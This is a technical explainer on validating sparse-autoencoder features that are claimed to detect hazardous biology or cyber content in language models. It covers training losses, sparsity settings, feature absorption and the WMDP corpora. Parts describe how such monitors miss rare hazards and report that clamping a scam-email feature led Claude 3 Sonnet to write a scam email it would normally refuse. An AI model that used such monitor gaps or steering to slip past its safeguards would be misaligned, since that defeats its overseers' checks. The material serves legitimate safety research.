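# Validating sparse autoencoder features for hazardous-domain concepts in language models

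## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what would make it a hazard feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few active features from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or the apostrophe in a contraction. Some respond to text about pathogens, weapons or attacks on computers, and these interest people who work on preventing misuse. A hazard feature is one that somebody claims represents hazardous content, rather than the wider subject around it. Most of the published evidence on hazard features concerns biology and small models with freely available weights, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing its domain and model.

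### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it back. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the model's activations there. In two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, the vector holds 512 and 1,024 numbers respectively.

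Language models are hard to read partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In the residual stream, there is little reason to expect concepts to line up with individual numbers at all, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They build on an explanation called superposition, which goes back to Elhage and colleagues (2022). In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space instead of its own number. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, they interfere with each other. Superposition therefore works only if each concept is rare enough that few occur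 at the same token.

The SAE relies on the superposition hypothesis, under which every activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set. If the hypothesis is correct, an SAE trained to reconstruct each activation from only a few directions should learn directions that are meaningful.

### The encoder, the decoder and a worked example

An SAE has two layers. The encoder computes one number per feature. In the formulation of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the activation of feature *i* is

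$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{enc}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

where **x** is the model's activation vector, **w** is a vector of learned weights, *b* is a learned offset, and ReLU turns any negative number into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

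*F* is the SAE's width, the number of features in its dictionary. Each **d** is a decoder direction, the vector its feature contributes when active, and **c** is another learned offset. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets so that the rebuilt vector is close to the original while few features are active. The L0 is the average number of features active on a token.

In a made-up example, a model has two dimensions and its SAE has four features. Their decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and somebody has labelled them "virology", "news style", "cooking" and "computer code". The encoder uses the same four vectors, with every offset at zero. At some token the model's activation is (3, 2). The encoder multiplies and adds to get 3, 2, −3 and −2, and ReLU sets the negatives to zero, leaving 3, 2, 0 and 0. The decoder then computes 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2), so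 two of the four features rebuild the activation exactly.

In this example, virology and cooking can share a dimension only because they rarely occur in the same token. A token with equal amounts of both would give (3, 0) + (−3, 0) = (0, 0), and neither feature would fire.

The labels did not affect the sum, so replacing "virology" with "bioweapons" would leave every number the same. A person or another model adds a label afterwards, and the evidence for it has to come from outside the arithmetic.

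### Safety-relevant features at the scale of a commercial model

Early SAE work used very small models, including a one-layer transformer. The search for safety-relevant features at scale began in May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. They took activations from the middle of the residual stream, where they expected to find abstract features, and trained three dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the features were dead, meaning they did not fire once over a sample of ten million tokens.

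Because nobody can read through millions of features by hand, Templeton and colleagues mostly searched with prompts, keeping the features that fired on every text about a concept and discarding those that also fired on contrasting texts. This way they found features for security flaws in code, deception, scam emails and, in the 34-million-feature dictionary, "developing biological weapons". The example texts for that last feature read like general discussion of the threat, like that in a policy briefing or an online forum, and none of them is a request for help. They fit a feature for the danger and a feature for the topic of conversation equally well.

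Anthropic's researchers examined whether the concept is reliably present when a feature fires (specificity), and whether changing the feature changes the model's output to match. They found it harder to measure sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature fires when the concept is present. This is a serious gap for a hazard feature, because a monitor with perfect specificity can still miss most of the hazardous content it is meant to catch. The researchers wrote that their work did not show any of these features to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly so.

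### What people want hazard features for

The obvious use of a hazard feature is to monitor it while the model processes a request, so that the provider can step in when it activates. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) argues that this approach also helps protect privacy, since the check needs only feature activations and a hospital could run it on its clinical assistant without the auditing software reading what staff typed.

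Other researchers want to use features to remove knowledge from models. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to suppress biology knowledge in two of Google's small Gemma models by intervening on chosen features. Editing features is more transparent than retraining a model to forget, because the person editing can at least see which features they changed.

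DeLeeuw's own purpose is to audit refusals. When a model declines a request, do its hazard features go quiet, or do they keep firing beneath the polite wording? DeLeeuw treats a refusal with active hazard features as shallow, and suspects that a small change of framing might undo it. (The work is a single author's preprint from a weekend hackathon, and its author calls the evidence preliminary.)

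### WMDP and the tiers

Each of these uses requires text sorted into hazardous and harmless, but responsible people do not publish the most hazardous text. Most researchers instead use a stand-in, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of 3,668 expert-written questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* divides knowledge into three bands: general science, which a model should keep; precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge; and actual instructions for weapons. The questions cover the middle band.

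Some evidence suggests that the proxy works. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive and used them as a private check. Two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers tried to remove the knowledge. However, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous text out of training data, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for blind guessing. It therefore kept 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone. Even when models cannot guess the answers this way, the score measures factual knowledge rather than the ability to apply it.

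For SAE research, the texts that accompany the questions matter more than the questions themselves. The forget corpus is text from the hazardous domain, and the retain corpus is harmless text for comparison. In biology, the forget corpus contains the papers from which the experts wrote the questions. It has 24,453 documents, according to *Deep Ignorance*, and researchers must apply for access. The biology retain corpus is a sample of general biology papers, excluding any that contain keywords from the hazardous topics. For the cybersecurity forget corpus, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for passages on offensive techniques and kept those that a language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for relevance and detail. This corpus has about 1,000 rows in the Center for AI Safety's online *WMDP Benchmark* collection. The cybersecurity retain corpus comes from searches on topics like databases and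 operating systems.

Comparing the two corpora therefore reveals differences in subject at least as much as differences in hazard. The biology forget corpus consists of published research, much of it with ordinary medical uses, and the retain corpus omits the same topics by design. The comparison is even cruder when researchers replace the retain corpus with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as Li and colleagues did in their unlearning experiments and Farrell and colleagues did when selecting features. A feature that fires on the forget corpus but not on WikiText may be responding to biology, or just to the writing style of journal articles.

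The corpora also don't match the questions closely. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on a method for removing knowledge, checked whether at least one of the longer words in each correct answer appears in the forget corpus. This was true for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and some of those matches are accidental. In one case, "special" in an answer about passwords matched "specially" in an unrelated document.

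DeLeeuw sorted prompts more finely, into three tiers: 23 benign, 30 dual-use and 22 hazard-adjacent. One benign prompt is about how undergraduate courses teach the entry of viruses into cells. A dual-use prompt is about how the biosafety literature discusses research that gives pathogens new abilities, and a hazard-adjacent one is about how the traits of airborne pathogens affect public-health planning. The dual-use tier is helpful because it shares a subject with both of the others. But DeLeeuw wrote every prompt to be suitable for a lecturer to say aloud in a university biology class, so even the hazard-adjacent prompts contain hazard-related vocabulary but very little hazardous content.

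### Four claims behind one label

Someone who labels a feature "bioweapons" could be making any of four different claims. It helps to try these claims on three texts: a harmless virology lecture, a news report on an outbreak, and a request for help causing an outbreak.

**The subject claim** is that the feature detects a subject, here dangerous pathogens. All three texts should activate it. This claim is the easiest to establish and to mistake for a stronger one. One feature that Farrell and colleagues studied in gemma-2b-it fires on text about natural selection, mutation and fitness. Its highest activation was 10.88 on WMDP biology text and 2.6 on ordinary web text. They called it a biology feature, which is fair, but someone who saw only those two numbers might have called it a hazard feature.

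**The hazard claim** is that the feature detects hazard within the subject. It should fire on the request but not on the lecture or the news report. Firing on the lecture would suggest that it tracks virology in general. Firing on the report, which is full of deaths and alarm but no use to an attacker, would suggest that it tracks a menacing tone. DeLeeuw found the first problem in features meant to track refusal in Gemma 2 2B-IT. They were active while the model complied with 82 of 100 benign biology prompts, and DeLeeuw concluded that they might be detecting biology rather than hazard.

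**The knowledge claim** is that the feature marks knowledge the model has. A model may classify the request as harmful without having the information needed to answer it. It may also summarise the lecture using facts that bear directly on the request, without the "bioweapons" feature activating. Testing this claim first requires showing that the model has the knowledge. Gemma-2b-it answered 44.0% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, slightly below the score for always picking the longest option. Farrell and colleagues therefore kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four answers, which left 172 of 1,273.

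**The effect claim** is that the feature changes what the model does. If it holds for the request, altering the feature should alter the reply, perhaps turning an answer into a refusal or the reverse. Templeton and colleagues showed something like this with a scam-email feature. When they forced the feature up, Claude 3 Sonnet could write a scam email that it would ordinarily decline to write. Firing alone does not establish an effect. On one WMDP question, the natural-selection feature in gemma-2b-it fired mainly on the correct answer, but when Farrell and colleagues set the feature to zero, the model still gave that answer a probability above 0.99.

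Which of these claims must hold depends on how the feature is used. Monitoring requires the hazard claim but not the effect claim, because a monitor only has to detect the hazard. Removing knowledge depends on the knowledge and effect claims, and if the feature covers a whole subject, removal also takes out harmless knowledge. Auditing refusals depends most on the hazard claim, because a feature that tracks biology in general will stay active even when the model correctly refuses a biology question.

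The usual tests bear on the claims unequally.

| Test | Procedure | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Category separation | Compare the feature's activity on hazardous and harmless text | Subject; hazard only if the harmless text shares the subject and style |
| Comparison with a linear probe | Train a linear classifier on the model's raw activations and see which detects better | Subject and hazard |
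| Frozen baseline | Repeat a test on an SAE with some parts fixed at, or held near, random values | Whether success on the subject or hazard claim owes anything to what the SAE learned |
| Automated interpretation | Have a language model label the feature, then check whether the label predicts when it fires | Subject; hazard if the check includes harmless text on the same subject |
| Clamping | Set the feature's activation to a chosen value while the model runs | Effect; knowledge in part, if WMDP questions follow |

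The knowledge claim is the least tested. The closest test is to clamp a feature and then ask the model WMDP questions, but a wrong answer may mean only that clamping has disrupted the model. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that their method changes the output and leaves the original knowledge in the weights.

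## How do the training loss and the sparsity setting shape the features?

An SAE is trained to reduce a loss that doesn't refer to pathogens or hazards, and it learns whatever features reduce that loss. Two SAEs trained on the same model, but with different losses or different limits on how many features may fire, can therefore contain quite different "pathogen" features, and they will miss different things.

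### The L1 penalty and why it shrinks activations

The early SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues had a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared distance between the model's activation and the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the feature activations, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. (Some researchers add more terms, such as a contrastive loss that pushes the codes of different categories of text apart.)

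Researchers want to limit the number of active features, but this number changes in whole steps, and the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. Researchers therefore use the sum of the activations as a substitute. However, this sum falls not only when a feature stops firing but also when it fires more weakly.

Suppose a feature should fire at 3, its decoder direction has length 1, and the sparsity weight λ is 1. An activation of 3 gives a perfect reconstruction and a loss of 0 + 3 = 3. An activation of 2.5 gives a worse reconstruction but a lower loss, 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. With one feature, the activation that minimizes the loss is λ/2 below the correct value, or zero if the correct value is less than λ/2. A feature that should fire at 0.4 therefore doesn't fire, and a faint trace of a concept is lost.

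*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes a related problem with ReLU. The encoder's output for a feature is usually high when the concept is present, but it can also be slightly above zero when the concept is absent, and ReLU keeps these small false positives. Lowering the encoder's offset removes them, but it also lowers every genuine activation by the same amount, because ReLU and the offset together determine both whether a feature is active and how strongly.

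### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule called TopK. At each token, the SAE keeps the *k* largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero. The loss contains only the reconstruction error, so nothing shrinks the activations, and the L0 is *k*. The OpenAI researchers used this rule to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

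The made-up SAE from earlier has four features with these directions: "virology" (1, 0), "news style" (0, 1), "cooking" (−1, 0) and "computer code" (0, −1). At one token in a news report about a virus, the model's activation is (2, 3), so the encoder outputs are 2, 3, −2 and −3. With *k* = 1, TopK keeps only the largest output, 3. "News style" fires, "virology" is set to zero, and the reconstruction is (0, 3), with a squared error of 4. At another token, the activation is (2, 1). The encoder output for "virology" is still 2, but it is now the largest, so "virology" fires.

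In a TopK SAE, whether a hazard feature fires depends on how strongly other features activate at the same token, because only the *k* largest activations are kept. A virology feature can therefore fire on one token but not on another, even when the model's activation has the same virology component at both, which is awkward for monitoring. One remedy is to replace the ranking with a threshold. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained a TopK SAE on GPT-4o with *k* = 64, then switched to a threshold chosen so that 64 features still fired on an average token. This allowed each feature's activation to be computed independently of the others.

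TopK also gives every token the same number of features, whether the token is a comma or a technical term. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls this a key drawback. BatchTopK relaxes the rule by ranking encoder outputs across a batch of tokens. If a batch contains two tokens, the one at (2, 3) and another at (0.5, 0.2), BatchTopK with *k* = 1 keeps two values, and both come from the first token. After training, researchers replace the ranking with a single threshold for all features.

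### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, θ, which the SAE learns in training:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An encoder output above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below becomes zero. If "virology" and "news style" both have a threshold of 1.5, a token with activation (2, 3) gives feature values of 2 and 3, and the reconstruction is exact. For a token with activation (2, 1), "virology" still fires at 2 but "news style" becomes 0, which leaves a squared error of 1.

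The loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times the number of active features, so it penalises how many features are active but not how strongly they activate. This makes the thresholds hard to train. A tiny change in a threshold usually changes nothing, because no encoder output lies close enough to be affected, so ordinary training gets no signal about which way to move it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead used the outputs within a narrow window around the threshold to estimate how moving it would change the average loss. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at the same L0, and people and language models found the two designs' features about equally easy to interpret.

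### Matryoshka SAEs

The training loss of a Matryoshka SAE is a sum over nested parts of its dictionary (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026, *SynthSAEBench*). In a dictionary of eight features, for example, the loss might add the error from reconstructing the activation with only the first two features, the error with the first four, and the error with all eight. Because the first two features affect all three errors, they lower the loss most by representing something common and general, and the later features can add detail.

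| Design | Features that stay active | What the loss penalises besides the final error | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | All with a positive encoder output | The sum of the activations | Too many active features |
| TopK | The *k* largest at each token | Nothing | Shrinkage, and no direct control of L0 |
| BatchTopK | On average *k* per token, ranked across a batch | Nothing | The same *k* for simple and complex tokens |
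| JumpReLU | Those above their own threshold | The number of active features | Shrinkage, and small false positives |
| Matryoshka | Depends on the rule it borrows, often BatchTopK | The errors of the smaller nested dictionaries | General features that break up in a large dictionary |

### Explained variance and dead features

Researchers usually compare these designs by explained variance:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}$$

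Here **x̄** is the mean activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than guessing the mean. The score doesn't measure whether the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything with one active feature per token, by having a direction for every possible activation, but would reveal nothing about the model.

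An SAE can also score well while making the model much worse at predicting text. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of their 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the harm to the model's predictions with the harm from deleting the activations entirely.

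Dead features, usually defined as those that haven't fired in ten million tokens, contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. They cut this to 7% in their largest SAE by starting the encoder and decoder with matching directions and by adding a loss term that trains dead features on whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. A working feature for a rare hazard that appears once in fifty million tokens of web text would usually count as dead under the ten-million-token cutoff, so someone who filters out dead features on ordinary text might discard it.

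### Splitting and absorption in a "pathogen" feature

Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for pathogens. A larger dictionary can reconstruct the same text more accurately with several narrower features, perhaps for hospital infections, virus genetics, outbreaks in the news and crop diseases. This is called feature splitting. The larger dictionary as a whole still covers pathogens, but anyone who labels just one of these features "pathogen" will miss what the others detect. If the four features fire on 50, 25, 15 and 10 out of a hundred passages about pathogens, a monitor that uses only the first misses half of them.

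Cunningham and colleagues found a concept split across several features in a small Pythia model. One feature fired almost only on apostrophes, but it missed some of them, so the label "apostrophe" was too broad. A second feature fired on apostrophes in words like "we'll", and a third on those in words like "don't". A person can find these fragments by listing the uses of the apostrophe and looking for each one. This is harder to do for pathogens because nobody has a complete list of the ways text can concern them.

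Feature absorption, studied in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), is harder to spot. It arises when one concept is a special case of another, as influenza is of pathogens. If the model represents "pathogen" by the direction (1, 0) and the extra information "influenza" by (0, 1), then text about influenza gives (1, 1) and text about some other pathogen gives (1, 0). The obvious dictionary has one feature for each direction, and both fire on influenza.

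A second dictionary has an "influenza" feature with the decoder direction (1, 1), which can reconstruct influenza text on its own. Its "pathogen" feature still has the decoder direction (1, 0), but its encoder weights are (1, −1). This encoder gives 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1 on other pathogens, so the feature fires, and 1 − 1 = 0 on influenza, so it does not. Both dictionaries reconstruct everything perfectly, but the second uses one active feature for influenza instead of two. A penalty or a tight limit on the number of active features therefore favours the second dictionary.

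The result is a "pathogen" feature that fires on every pathogen except influenza. All the text that activates it is about pathogens, so reading those examples would never reveal the gap. Finding it requires running influenza text through the SAE and seeing that the feature doesn't fire. The gap is likely to fall on a common case, because a special case can absorb the general concept only if it has its own feature, and the special cases that do tend to be the ones that come up often.

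Matryoshka SAEs discourage feature absorption. If the "pathogen" feature sits in a small nested dictionary with no room for an "influenza" feature, that dictionary's reconstruction error rises when "pathogen" fails to fire on text about influenza. Splitting is also less of a problem, because the few broad features in the small dictionary must reconstruct the model's activations without the narrow ones.

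### What happens when the L0 is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, roughly the number of concepts the model represents at an average token, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong features. In their view, choosing the L0 is therefore more than a trade between accuracy and readability.

Their proof includes an example small enough to work by hand. It has two abstract concepts, which this report calls "pathogen" and "laboratory". They lie at right angles, and each has strength 1. Only "pathogen" is present on 40% of tokens, both are present on another 40%, and neither is present on the remaining 20%. The SAE may use only one feature per token.

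A correct "pathogen" feature points along (1, 0). When "pathogen" occurs alone, the error is 0. When "pathogen" and "laboratory" both occur, the feature leaves "laboratory" out and the error is 1. Each case has probability 0.4, so the average error is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the feature instead points along (0.6, 0.4), scaled to length 1, the error when "pathogen" occurs alone rises to 0.308, but the error when both occur falls to 0.077. The average is then 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 = 0.154, well under half the correct feature's error. Because training reduces the average error, it moves the feature away from the correct direction.

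Because the L0 was too low, the tilted feature blends two ordinary subjects, pathogens and laboratories. It fires at 0.83 on pathogens alone and at 1.39 on pathogens in laboratories, so its strongest examples are all about pathogens in laboratories. Someone who read only those examples might well conclude that the feature detects dangerous research.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw the same thing in simulations. In one, an average of two out of five concepts were present at a time, and the first concept tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE with the correct features and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The features for the other four concepts each gained a component of the first concept. When the first concept tended not to occur with the others, those features gained a negative component of it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso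 suggest that a feature for French poetry might similarly contain a negative component of Harry Potter.

A larger simulation had 50 concepts, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0, so choosing the SAE with the lower error would have selected the wrong one. Mixing affected every feature at this L0. An L0 of 18 also produced mixed features, but many others were correct. Raising the L0 later in training didn't fully repair an SAE that had started with too low a value, though one that started too high recovered when the researchers lowered it.

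Nobody knows how many concepts are present in a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect sign. If many features contain pieces of the same concepts, their decoder directions should resemble one another more than usual. They average this resemblance over all pairs and look for the L0 below which it rises sharply. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, this threshold was around 200, and small groups of features did best on more than 100 classification tasks at roughly the same L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, they put the correct L0 at 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed, which cover a variety of models, had an L0 below 100.

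The comparison is worrying, but the estimate is rough. In one layer of Gemma-2-2b, the resemblance hardly changed over a wide range of L0 values, and the researchers recommend their measure more for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one. There may also be no single best value. At an L0 of 750 in layer 12, some features seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed, as if the setting were too low for some and too high for others. A high L0 harmed JumpReLU SAEs less than BatchTopK SAEs, probably because each JumpReLU feature has its own threshold.

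### Width, and the choice between misses and false alarms

The correct L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 features for the 50 concepts in their larger simulation, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common concepts present at once. Even then, the features contained parts of the concepts that had no feature of their own. An SAE with too few features therefore mixes concepts, while a larger one may split a concept across several features. Features from SAEs of different widths can have the same label but activate on different amounts of text.

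Real language models have the same tension. Gao and colleagues tested SAEs of many sizes on GPT-2 small, using 61 yes-or-no classification tasks on matters such as sentiment and language. Wider SAEs generally had better single features for these tasks. Raising *k* improved performance at first and then reduced it, and also made the features harder to describe by short patterns of words. A researcher who picks the SAE whose features are easiest to label may therefore get features that are worse at detecting concepts.

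The L0 also affects which mistakes a feature makes when it is used as a monitor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench, a larger artificial test with 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions. Some of these concepts tend to occur together, and others are special cases of more general ones. As the L0 rose from 15 to 45, recall rose (features activated on more of their concept's occurrences), but precision fell (a smaller share of their activations were correct). The best design, Matryoshka, had an F1 score of about 0.88 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Linear probes trained on the same activations, with correct labels for the 4,096 most common concepts, had an average F1 of 0.974.

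### A test with 3,200 known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an SAE with a suitable width and the correct L0 finds the right features. The researchers made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, adding up about 20 directions with varying strengths for each activation. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on these activations with exactly 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20. Nobody could know the correct values of these settings for a real model.

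Korznikov and colleagues scored each true direction by its cosine similarity to the closest decoder direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the first version of the test, all 3,200 features were equally common, and TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a similarity above 0.8. The researchers think TopK did better because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

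In the second version, some features were much more common than others, as seems true of real models. The most common could appear in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, and almost all the features they recovered were the most common ones.

This pattern follows from the loss, which is an average over activations. If two features are equally strong but one is 20,000 times as common, failing to represent the common one adds about 20,000 times as much to the loss, so rare features barely affect it. An SAE can also approximate a rare feature by combining directions it already has, since 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions can be combined in many ways. The reconstruction is then passable, but no single SAE feature represents the rare concept.

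Hazardous concepts are likely to be rare, because ordinary web text contains a lot about disease but very little about deliberately misusing a particular pathogen. If real SAEs behave like those in this test, the general subject will get its own feature, but the hazard within it may not. Searching the dictionary for the hazard would then return the closest match, the subject feature.

It is uncertain how far the test applies to real models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* the features occur independently, whereas real concepts come in related groups. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test could only be harder. But their artificial space may already be more crowded than a real one. By a rough calculation, an average direction in their test has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its closest neighbour. The figure for SynthSAEBench is 0.15, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso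 estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2b would need a billion features to be as crowded as SynthSAEBench. Nobody knows how many features a real model has, or whether every concept corresponds to a single direction.

The ranking of the designs is even less certain. Korznikov and colleagues themselves call TopK's advantage an artifact of the simplified test. It did not carry over to real activations from Gemma-2-2B, where TopK SAEs with some parts held at or near random values did nearly as well as fully trained ones. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best features but rather poor reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on the same benchmark and found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the least, though they used a different score, which may explain some of the disagreement. In their run, the designs that reconstructed better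 also recovered features better, or very nearly so, which suggests that explained variance has some value for comparing SAEs with the same settings. It is still a poor guide to how many features an SAE has found. BatchTopK with an L0 of 100 explained 89% of the variance, but its average similarity to the true features was only 0.49.

The better scores on SynthSAEBench offer little reassurance about rare hazards. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the rarest concepts to appear about once in 2,000 activations, more than a hundred times as often as the rarest in Korznikov and colleagues' test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also gave their SAEs 4,096 features for 16,384 concepts, because they expect real SAEs to have fewer features than the model has concepts. The F1 score of 0.88 is an average over the SAE's features, each compared with the concept it matches best. A concept that no feature matches doesn't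 lower the score, so an SAE could score well and still have no feature for the hazard that somebody wants to monitor.

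## Does training on hazardous-domain text give better features?

An SAE trained on ordinary web text may have no feature for a rare hazard, because the hazard adds little to the average loss. Researchers have tried three remedies: mixing extra domain text into the general training data, training or fine-tuning a separate SAE on domain text, and adding a loss term that uses category labels. The results suggest that domain text helps an SAE cover a domain's rarer concepts, but there is much less evidence that it produces a feature for the hazard itself rather than for the broader subject.

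### Mixing in extra domain text

Suppose a hazardous concept appears on one token in 100,000 in web text, but on one in 100 in specialist biology text. If biology text makes up 10% of the training mix and web text the rest, the concept appears on about one token in 1,000, and failing to represent it adds about a hundred times as much to the autoencoder's training loss as it would with web text alone. Ordinary virology also becomes more common, though, so the hazardous concept becomes more frequent relative to topics like cooking and football, but not relative to related harmless concepts in biology.

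In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic added extra synthetic biology text to an SAE's training data, then trained classifiers on the SAE's features to tell harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones. The extra text improved classification on every test set except the human-written one. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

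Both the added text and the test sets where scores improved were synthetic, so some of the gain may come from features that represent the style of synthetic prompts. The classifiers also used many features at once, so a better score doesn't show that any single feature represents the hazard better.

Gains like this need a control, since changing the training text can alter an SAE's performance even without a special domain. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) compares SAEs trained on FineWeb and on the Pile, two large general text collections. For Gemma 2B, classifiers built on the SAEs judged the sentiment of film reviews with 83.9% accuracy using FineWeb and 80.9% using the Pile. For Pythia 2.8B on a grammar test, FineWeb did worse, at 63.7% against 67.8%. An improvement of three or four points from biology text could therefore come from switching corpora alone. A fair control would be an SAE trained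 on the same number of tokens from another source.

### Fine-tuning an SAE on one domain

Templeton and colleagues suggested that if a concept appears once in a billion tokens, an SAE might need about a billion features to capture it reliably. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) looked for a method that takes less compute. They continued training an existing general SAE on text from one domain and called the result a specialized SAE.

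Their physics experiment used an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 12 of Gemma-2b. They started with 9,200 tokens from physics papers and searched OpenWebText, a general web corpus, for similar passages until they had 13.9 million tokens. They then fine-tuned the SAE on these passages for 1,000 steps. As a control, they fine-tuned the same SAE on OpenWebText as a whole.

To compare the SAEs, they replaced Gemma's activations with each SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted physics text, at L0 values from 60 to 140. The control did worst. Finding the passages by matching keywords worked reasonably well when the test text was physics papers, but much less well when it was physics questions and instructions. Matching by meaning, using a second neural network that turns each passage into a vector, worked better on both.

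Training on the seed text for several passes improved the SAE's results on papers but worsened them on instructions. Muhamed and colleagues think the SAE was fitting the format of a paper. An SAE trained on WMDP's biology forget corpus runs the same risk, because that corpus also consists of papers, while a monitor has to process requests.

Muhamed and colleagues also checked whether the specialized SAE covered rarer concepts. For each feature, they listed the ten tokens that its decoder direction promotes most strongly in the model's output. They counted how many tokens in the physics papers appeared on at least one list. At an L0 of 100, the specialized SAE covered many more of the rare tokens than the control did, and these were often physics terms. The results were similar in a comparable experiment on toxic text.

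This is good evidence that domain text helps with rare vocabulary. In biology, the equivalent would be features for the names of uncommon pathogens, and these names appear in vaccine research as well as in requests for help with an attack.

A third experiment tested whether the features were more useful. The researchers trained a classifier on Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They then deleted the SAE features most responsible for the gender signal and tested the classifier on equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and profession. They had trained the specialized SAEs on 8 million extra tokens, which they found using just five example biographies.

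| Accuracy on the worst of the four groups | General SAE | Specialized SAE |
|---|---|---|
| After deleting gender features | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| After also retraining the classifier | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| SAE cut to an eighth of its width, after deleting features | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| SAE cut to an eighth of its width, after also retraining | 57.1% | 88.5% |

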